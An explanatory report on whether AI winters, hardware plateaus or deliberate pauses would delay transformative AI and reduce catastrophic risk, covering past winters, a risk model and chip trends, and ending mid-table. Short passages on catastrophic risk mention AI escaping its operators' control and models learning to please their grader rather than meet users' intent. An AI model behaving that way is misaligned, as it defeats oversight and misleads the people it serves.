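# Could an AI winter or a hardware plateau delay transformative AI, and would the delay reduce catastrophic risk?

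## What could slow AI down, and what a delay would have to change

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Under his more detailed definition, an AI system qualifies if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change, or if it could do the jobs that employed most full-time workers in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people. It also qualifies if it leads to surveillance or weapons powerful enough to transform society directly. The term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person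 can, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. Karnofsky wanted it to also cover a system with superhuman ability in only a few areas, provided that those areas mattered enough.

Progress towards transformative AI could slow without anyone deciding to slow it. An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. By the usual count there have been two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. A hardware plateau is a period in which chips stop, or nearly stop, giving more computation per dollar and per watt. One year without improvement is not enough to show a plateau. For example, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation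 of Nvidia chips.

A deliberate pause is a slowdown that developers or governments choose, whether they stop work or only reduce its pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a slower pace on 12 September 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of his request, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. Whoever chooses a pause can, at least in principle, decide which work stops and which continues, whereas nobody chooses what a winter or a plateau stops.

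### Which inputs each slowdown cuts

AI progress draws on money, chips, electricity, data, researchers and algorithms. Money pays for the rest. Chips and electricity together supply training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and data is what the model learns from. Researchers find better algorithms, and this algorithmic progress gives the same capability for less computation. The three slowdowns reach these inputs in different ways:

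| Input | AI winter | Hardware plateau | Deliberate pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Falls first and furthest | Can keep growing, but each dollar buys no more computation | Can keep growing, unless investors expect a long pause |
| Chips | Developers buy fewer; designs may still improve for other customers | Stop improving; factories can still make more of them | Keep improving and accumulating, unless the pause covers them |
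| Electricity | Developers cancel new sites | Demand rises in step with computation, since new chips save no power | Construction can continue |
| Data | Companies pay for less of it; ordinary text and records still accumulate | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| Researchers | Some leave the field | Stay, with more reason to work on efficiency | Stay, and may move to safety work |
| Algorithms | Improve more slowly | Keep improving, though experiments cost more | Depends on whether the pause covers research or only large training runs |

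Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute to developers running more chips in parallel, training for longer, and using better chips. A hardware plateau would end only the last of these. Developers could still add machines (horizontal scaling), and higher spending already accounts for most of the growth. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year and training costs about 3.5-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 for cheaper computation. But without better chips, every further increase in compute requires proportionally more money and power. If investors refuse to pay, the plateau turns into a winter. A winter could also cause a plateau, because chip makers that lose their AI customers have less to spend on the next generation of chips.

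An AI winter would cut funding, which pays for the other inputs to AI progress, but its effect on them would lag. Very large data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so sites close to completion when the money ran out would probably open anyway. Chips already installed would keep working, and people would keep the knowledge they had. The winter would prevent research and construction that had not yet begun.

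Researchers are the hardest input to classify, because AI systems now do part of their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside examination of this at a single company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from the use of AI in development, though METR considers this number very uncertain. These findings lend some support to the idea of a software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research enough that progress accelerates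 without more hardware. If that happened, a hardware plateau might cause very little delay. But researchers need computation to run experiments, with or without AI help, and Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period, so the findings do not settle how research would fare if that growth stopped.

No winter was under way in late 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning introduced at that time, according to Epoch AI's figures of 5 November 2026. Anthropic's own version of the index showed its models improving 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. Customers were not losing interest either. OpenAI's *The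 demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of its own business users, found that weekly requests per user to its most capable models grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November. How much these gains matter outside tests is in dispute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark-based forecasts imply. A gap between test scores and useful work could eventually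 disappoint investors, but they had not yet pulled out because of it.

### The danger that a delay is supposed to reduce

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, harm on the scale of whole societies or of humanity. A system might escape its operators' control and act against them. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen or disable a country's infrastructure, or a small group might use it to take power permanently. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. Concern is mainly about systems more capable than those of 2026, though how much more capable is uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models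 of July 2026 posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but the score is only a proxy for what they want, so the system may learn to please its grader, whether a person or another AI system. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the AI commentator thezvi complained that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user had asked for, and seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression of a mild case, and a misread request does little harm. The worry is about systems that can act on a large scale and whose work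 people can no longer check.

### Less likely, or only later

A slowdown's effect on safety depends on how many years it adds before transformative AI and whether those years make catastrophe less likely or only postpone it.

The delay to transformative AI need not equal the length of the slowdown. If progress runs at half speed for six years, transformative AI arrives three years late, or less if developers catch up afterwards, such as by using computing power that built up unused (a compute overhang). A winter that begins after transformative AI has arrived does not delay it. There is also no agreed baseline arrival date from which to measure a delay. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and thought very high uncertainty was the only defensible position.

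Any delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe before a fixed year, which is easy to confuse with lowering the chance that one ever happens. Suppose that transformative AI carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe whenever it comes, and that a winter moves it from 2035 to 2045. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 drops to almost nothing, but the chance that one ever happens stays at 10 percent. The ten extra years may still be worth having for the people who live through them, though some people will die in that time of diseases that advanced technology might have cured. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that a moral view concerned only with people already alive favours speed for this reason.

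A delay affects state risk and step risk differently. State risk is danger that builds up with each month spent in a given situation, while step risk is danger that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. Consider a household with old wiring. The state risk is the small chance of fire each month, which adds up the longer the family waits to replace the wiring. The step risk is the chance that someone gets a fatal shock during the replacement, which is the same in May as in October if the same person does the job with the same tools. Waiting makes sense if the family spends the summer finding a better electrician, but otherwise it only adds several months of fire risk.

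EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom (*Superintelligence*, 2014) and gives asteroid impact as a typical state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. According to the entry, there is no presumption for or against postponing a step risk, because the effect of a delay depends on what changes before the step. Classifying AI as a step risk is a simplification. AI systems already in use carry some state risk, since criminals can misuse them at any time, and the path to transformative AI may consist of many steps.

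The condition that a delay must meet can be written down. Let *r* be the probability of catastrophe if the step to transformative AI happens now, and *r′* the probability if it happens after *D* more years. Let *s* be the probability of some other catastrophe in each year of waiting. The chance of coming through safely is 1 − *r* without the delay and (1 − *s*)^*D* × (1 − *r′*) with it, so the delay lowers the overall probability of catastrophe only if

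(1 − *s*)^*D* × (1 − *r′*) > 1 − *r*.

In an invented example, the step risk is 10 percent and the delay lasts five years. If waiting carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the delay reduces total risk only if the step risk falls below about 9.5 percent. If waiting carries a risk of 1 percent a year, the step risk has to fall nearly by half, to below about 5.4 percent. A delay that leaves the step risk unchanged doesn't reduce total risk, however large the step risk is.

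This last point qualifies a rule that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) proposes. The paper argues that superintelligent AI could reduce most other existential risks, so postponing it leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. Under the rule, a delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it if AI risk is comparatively low. The comparison matters because a large AI risk leaves more room for improvement and a small *s* means that waiting adds little risk. But a large AI risk gives no reason to wait if delay would not reduce it. For a delay to lower total risk, protections must improve enough during the added years to reduce AI risk by more than waiting adds.

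A delay could lower the risk if researchers made headway on alignment, or if governments passed laws and built the capacity to enforce them. Neither would happen just because time passed, and a winter might well cut funding for safety research along with everything else. A hardware plateau could also reduce risk without any extra preparation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks abundant hardware lets developers build a powerful system by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, and scarce hardware would make that harder. But a delay could also make *r′* higher than *r*, for example if the slowdown ended in a sudden rush.

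Most of the available evidence is about how long a delay would last. Records from past winters show how long funding stayed low and which work survived, although much of that money came from governments and today's comes mainly from companies. Chip measurements can reveal an approaching plateau, and engineering studies can estimate how far developers would get by adding machines despite it. Market and supply data help estimate how likely investment is to collapse. Forecasting models turn such figures into dates, but the results are only as good as the models' assumptions. Surveys can cover both the delay and the danger, but they record only expert opinion. There is less evidence on whether a delay would make catastrophe less likely. It consists of arguments about what people would do with more time, cases that can show whether developers caught up after a comparable slowdown, and mathematical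 models that weigh state risk against step risk using numbers that nobody has been able to measure.

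## What the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s show

The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to about 2000. Funding for one branch of the field, machine translation, began to decline before 1974. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, since the mid-1950s. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them on this research.

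### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found no shortage of translators. About 500 translators in Washington had registered for work with the US Employment Service, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Georgetown University had worked on machine translation for eight years, but when its researchers tried to produce usable translations in 1962, they needed people to correct the output, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. In a comparison using physics texts, people who read uncorrected machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Correction reduced the comprehension gap to 13 percent, but the Air Force was paying $36 per thousand Russian words for corrected machine translation, while outside contractors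 charged $33.

The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future. It still wanted the government to fund the study of language by computer, as science, and Pierce thought $2.5 to $3 million a year would be reasonable. Its often-repeated figure for past spending is about $20 million over ten years. The largest part came from the Air Force, whose spending went up and down a good deal:

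| Fiscal year | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force support for machine translation ($ thousand) | 400 | 700 | 800 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 927 | 561 | 600 | 2,045 | 680 |

In *ALPAC*, John Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, thinks that US research in the field received only $12 to $13 million, because the total also includes computer equipment, foreign research and the cost of the committee. He credits the report with ending substantial US funding for some twenty years, but warns against exaggerating its effect. Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended their projects before it appeared, and Georgetown had received no money since 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee for *Science*, found only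 a few American institutions still working on machine translation.

Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. But he objects that it considered only the needs of US government agencies and scientists, and overlooked those of commerce. It also compared general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with a 1954 demonstration whose output naturally read better because it handled only a few chosen sentences.

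### Lighthill's survey and the DARPA cuts

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with comments from four other scientists in a collection known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

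Lighthill divided AI by purpose. Some researchers wanted to automate particular tasks, and others used computers to test theories of the brain and nervous system. He thought both groups had made respectable progress, though less than people had expected. Machines could read printed characters, but progress in speech recognition and translation was very disappointing. He placed the building of robots between these two kinds of work, meaning devices that imitate human abilities without doing anything useful. Its defenders said that it linked the two, but Lighthill reported a widespread feeling that it had disappointed most of all. This mattered because he saw no reason to treat AI as one field without such a link.

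The survey was less independent than it looked. Jon Agar's study of the affair, *What is science for* (2020), shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls quite a strong one. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject and cited no specific papers. The British cut is therefore weak evidence that AI had reached a technical dead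 end, since the council had its own reasons for wanting a negative answer.

British universities and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to the overview printed with Lighthill's survey. Some research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme began only with a review meeting in September 1982. That meeting led to the AI part of Alvey, a £350 million government computing programme.

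In the United States, the decisive funder was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA. By Haigh's account, it reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, with no formal competition and no promised results. Congress ended this arrangement for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many members thought the military had too much influence over universities, and Congress passed laws in 1969 and 1973 that restricted defence research money to work with a direct military purpose.

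AI researchers had also disappointed the agency. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of the field, DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract at Carnegie Mellon University in 1974 because its speech-recognition system understood English only if the speaker put the words in a particular order. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, told Crevier that some DARPA staff wanted to teach researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. Other accounts are milder. The five-year speech programme finished on schedule in 1976, and one of Carnegie Mellon's systems came closest to the original goals. The large laboratories clearly lost money, but these figures are for single contracts and do not give a total for the field.

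### Was there a first winter at all?

Haigh thinks there was no AI winter in the 1970s. To measure the whole field, he used membership records from SIGART, the AI special interest group of the ACM, the main American society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew about 19 percent a year before the supposed winter and 23 percent a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common through the 1970s in Google's collection of English-language books. Haigh suspects that the story of a winter comes from the leaders of a few elite laboratories, who did lose money and who later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

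These numbers are good evidence of interest in AI but poor evidence of funding. Joining a society costs little, and a new member at a small college would not make up for the loss of a laboratory with its own large computer. American universities also awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years earlier, so some growth in any specialist group was likely, although SIGART grew faster than its parent society. Haigh himself acknowledges that the best-known laboratories may have suffered.

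If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, the 1970s meet only the funding condition, and only in some places. Britain comes closest to a full winter. In the United States, a few rich laboratories struggled while the field as a whole grew. That leaves the 1980s downturn as the only clear case for estimating delay.

### Expert systems and the crash of the late 1980s

The boom of the early 1980s came from expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions with a few hundred or a few thousand rules. Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes how people built them. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules and loaded them into a program that drew conclusions from them. When the program got a test case wrong, the engineer traced the error back through the rules and asked the specialist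 what to change. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into assembly plans. It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

By 1985 companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, most of it on their own AI departments. Japan's trade ministry also set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to produce computers that could reason and hold a conversation. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had done most to develop expert systems, promoted the view that the project threatened American industry. DARPA returned to funding AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, and within two years had spent $100 million on 92 projects. It told Congress to expect military applications, including self-driving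 vehicles.

Some researchers were already uneasy in 1984, when a panel at the meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) discussed what might go wrong. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for five years ahead, which he thought unlikely. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation would come to nothing, start-ups would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. Histories often credit this panel with coining "AI winter", but McDermott said that some people already used the term.

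Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how this could happen. Large companies were opening AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they hired staff who had read a book on the subject. When these groups produced less than expected, the heads of the companies would complain to senior Defense Department officials, whose opinion counted for more than that of DARPA's specialists. DARPA's representative, Ron Ohlander, considered a modest retreat possible but thought that government funding, once started, was likely to continue for a while.

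The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. These were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI. Two companies that came out of MIT sold them. By 1987, ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems ran Lisp well enough and cost less. According to Crevier, an industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. Customers left because general-purpose computers were improving so fast, not because of a shortage of computing power.

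Expert systems failed more slowly. They were meant to replace experts, but they failed because companies needed other experts to maintain them. Haigh reports that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989, and few firms could afford that many. He contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which university researchers and start-ups commercialised at about the same time. Databases became standard in companies because they kept earning more than they cost.

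Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as clever programming and cut AI funding deeply. The agency gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of that year and shifted its focus to high-performance computing. General budget cuts also contributed. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its original goals.

Haigh's claim that McDermott's disaster happened just as described is a little too strong. McDermott had imagined that researchers would be unable to get money for anything connected with AI. But DARPA's speech research went well, and a military planning program from Strategic Computing saved a great deal of money in the 1991 Gulf War. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Interest did collapse in the English-speaking countries. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence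 less than a third as often as at the late-1980s peak, which is why Haigh describes a two-decade slump, longer than the usual dates suggest.

### What carried on

Research on neural networks, the networks of simulated neurons that led to today's systems, played little part in the boom. The leading American textbooks taught AI as the manipulation of symbols by rules. In one of them, published in 1983, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Neural-network research had its own winter after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of the simple networks then in use, and funding was scarce through the 1970s. Interest revived in the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart and others showed how to train networks with several layers. Expert systems were still near their peak at the time.

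When the name "artificial intelligence" became an embarrassment, these researchers worked under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so use of the phrase fell more than the work itself did. Speech recognition moved to statistical methods, some of which came from the Carnegie Mellon group that had lost its contract, and by 2001 it was a $4 billion market. Universities also kept teaching AI. A task force on the American computing curriculum named it one of nine core areas in 1988, and the standard curriculum of 1991 included it for all students. The list of Haigh's columns that appears beside *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM describes the winter years as a time when loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. If that is right, the winter may have sped up some of the work that mattered later, even though it slowed the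 field as a whole.

### Moravec's claim about computers

Moravec had another explanation for the slow progress. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he claimed that the power available to a single AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers became much cheaper in those years, but laboratories bought more and cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones. He wrote that the power per program doubled every year after 1990.

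The machines that AI researchers used broadly support his claim. Most American groups of the early 1970s worked on a DEC PDP-10, which executed between a few hundred thousand and about two million instructions per second, depending on the model. Manufacturers used the VAX, common in laboratories around 1980, as their standard for one million instructions per second. A large computer of 1960 was several times slower than that, so speeds rose somewhat at the start of the period. Workstations on sale by 1989 exceeded ten million, so the plateau also ended slightly early. But the rise is tiny compared with what a constant budget could have bought. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it multiplies by about 33,000 in thirty years.

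Faster computers did exist. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 could perform over a hundred million calculations a second on suitable problems, and weather forecasters and weapons laboratories used such machines. AI programs seldom ran on them, partly because of the price and partly because they were poorly suited to Lisp. So the thirty flat years that Moravec describes reflect what laboratories could afford and chose to buy, not a hardware plateau. This makes computing power and funding hard to separate as causes. The two were plainly connected in Britain, where pressure from Edinburgh for a PDP-10 of its own was part of the background to Lighthill's survey.

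### How many years did the winters cost?

Nobody can observe how much faster research would have gone if funding had held up, so any estimate of the delay depends on a guess. By the usual dates, the winters lasted nineteen years in total. If progress ran at half speed throughout, they delayed AI by nine and a half years. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, only the thirteen years after 1987 count, and a slowdown of a quarter in those years would have delayed AI by just over three years.

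The winters may not have delayed AI at all, if it had to wait for cheap computation anyway. Suppose researchers would have had the right methods in year *M* and could have afforded enough computation in year *C*. Useful AI then arrives in whichever year is later. If *M* is 1995 and *C* is 2010, a winter that delays the methods by ten years does not delay AI, because the methods are still ready in 2005. A winter that delays them by twenty years, to 2015, delays AI by five years.

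The history of neural networks fits this fairly well. The basic training method was widely known by 1986, but the result that persuaded most of the field came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its makers trained it on over a million labelled images, using two graphics chips designed for video games. Gamers had paid for the chips' development and the pictures came from the web, so AI budgets had little influence on when either became available. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, had expected something similar in the 1960s, when he told ALPAC that if fully automatic translation was possible at all, advances in computers would eventually make it economical.

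Yngve also said that researchers lacked basic knowledge and that nobody could guess how long they would need to acquire it. This is the best argument that the winters delayed progress. People learn which methods work by trying them, so *M* depends on how many people are trying and what machines they have. Between 1986 and 2012, researchers found several improvements that made large networks easier to train, and a better-funded field might have found them earlier. Money can also bring *C* forward. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a laboratory with ten times the budget gets the same computing power between six and seven years sooner. A winter that cut budgets to a tenth and kept them there could have delayed the large experiments by as much, even if computation was the only obstacle.

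AI's founders thought the field had lost valuable time. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports on a panel at MIT where Minsky and others criticised decades of poor progress and called for a return to research driven by curiosity instead of narrow applications. AlexNet, which appeared the following year, came from a line of work that the founders had mostly neglected, so their criticism applies more to symbolic AI than to the field as a whole.

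All this is consistent with a delay of zero to ten years. A delay of under five years seems more likely, mainly because most of the funding lost in the second winter had been going to rule-based systems, which did not lead to the systems of the 2020s. If the boom had continued, much of the extra spending would probably have gone to more rule-based systems.

### How far two winters can guide a forecast

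There are only two AI winters to learn from, or one if Haigh is right. The field was also very small then. The main international AI conference of 1977 had nearly 1,000 registrants, and one agency could change the prospects of the leading American laboratories by rewriting its rules. Companies today would withdraw their money for different reasons than the governments that paid for most of the earlier research. A winter now would also cut funding for the methods that are producing the results, so it might do more damage than the cuts that ended the expert-systems boom.

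Chips kept improving throughout both downturns because customers outside AI paid for them. When interest in AI returned, researchers could buy far more computation than before the cuts. The past winters therefore cannot show how long a slowdown would last if chips stopped improving at the same time, or if AI developers bought so many chips that a drop in their spending slowed the chip makers too.

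The AI winters provide almost no evidence on whether a delay makes AI safer. Hardly anyone was doing alignment research in 1974 or 1987, so nobody can check whether such work advanced or declined while the rest of the field was short of money. The closest the 1984 panel came to the subject was when Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, urged AI researchers to think about the human consequences of their work, as physicists did about arms control. He was concerned about unemployment and surveillance.

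## Measurements of chip progress and the slowing of Moore's law

Computer chips kept improving through both AI winters, and two regularities explain most of that improvement. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (electronic switches) on a chip doubles at a steady rate, usually given as every two years. Dennard scaling is the rule that as transistors shrink, their power use falls in proportion to their area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat however many transistors it holds. Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, and Moore's law has slowed since then.

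Moore's law began as a statement about cost. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in Electronics (1965) that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He had drawn a line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore separated the growth due to larger chips from the growth due to finer lines, which had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5. He also lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years.

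### How Dennard scaling worked and why it ended

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without otherwise changing its behaviour. The designer divides every dimension and voltage by a factor κ and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The current then falls by a factor of κ. Power, which is voltage times current, falls by a factor of κ², as does the transistor's area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. The smaller transistor also switches κ times faster. The researchers built transistors to test the rule with κ = 5, and the measurements closely matched it.

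A transistor should pass no current when the voltage on its gate is below a certain threshold, but a little leaks through. Shrinking the transistor does not change how sensitive this leakage is to the threshold. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can raise the leakage up to tenfold, so cutting it from 0.3 to 0.18 volts can raise the leakage up to a hundredfold. Dennard and his colleagues pointed out the problem in 1974, when thresholds were about 2 volts and there was plenty of room to lower them.

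By the early 2000s, designers could not lower a transistor's threshold voltage further without wasting too much power. Nor could they lower the supply voltage much without slowing the transistor, because its speed depends on the margin between the two voltages. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation of chips. The layer that insulates the gate was also reaching its minimum practical thickness. It leaks significantly when it is less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

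The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of κ cut this energy by a factor of κ³, but if the voltage stays fixed, the energy falls only by a factor of κ. Suppose a new generation halves a transistor's area, so κ is about 1.4. Each square millimetre then holds twice as many transistors, each using 1/1.4 of the energy per switch, so it gives off 1.4 times as much heat at the same clock speed. If the clock also runs 1.4 times faster, the heat doubles.

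Chips could not take much more heat, because designers had already raised clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed. Power density had grown 30-fold in two decades. Clock speeds had stopped rising by 2007. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz desktop processor in 2004, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at about half that speed. Designers used the additional transistors to do more work in parallel. As Horowitz and colleagues explain, two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, if the task can be divided. Neural network computations divide very well, so the end of Dennard scaling hurt AI less than most other software.

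### Four measures that have come apart

Transistor density, cost per transistor, computation per watt and price-performance (computation per second per dollar of hardware) no longer improve together, although people often use "Moore's law" for any improvement in chips.

Transistor density is still rising, but more slowly than it used to. Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, had about 25 million transistors per square millimetre, and the H100, released in 2022, had 98 million, which is a doubling about every three years.

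Cost per transistor may have stopped falling. If a new manufacturing process fits 20 percent more transistors on a silicon wafer but the wafer costs 20 percent more, each transistor costs the same. Milind Shah of Google told a conference in December 2023 that cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation, which went into production in 2011. Chipmakers do not publish their costs, so this is hard to check.

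*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that computation per watt doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For leading AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is about 32 percent a year.

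Price-performance has held up best. Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, after inflation. The trend from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 is 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66), a doubling every 1.7 years. The quarterly data show how uneven the growth was:

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell chips' share of spending |
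|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 79% |

Almost all the growth came while buyers were switching to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. Growth slowed again at the end of 2025, when the switch was nearly complete. The 49 percent figure also depends on the method. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year. Longer series show slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling every 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning, and the November 2026 overview gives 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The higher recent figure makes a recent slowdown unlikely, but it does not prove an acceleration, because the series cover different chips and count performance differently.

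Price-performance also depends on prices, which can change without any technical progress. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 gave 25 percent more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, although the chip had not changed. Nvidia had cut its price from about $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounted for the rest of the gain. Google's TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, partly because Epoch AI uses the price that Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's price includes a large profit. If competition reduced that profit, price-performance would rise, but it could not keep rising this way once the profit was gone.

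### Which gains can happen only once

If transistors are not getting cheaper, most of the improvement must come from using them better. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a 5,000-fold increase in the performance of a single chip over twelve years. His five factors multiply to roughly that total:

| Source | Gain, 2012 to 2024 | Can it continue? |
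|---|---|---|
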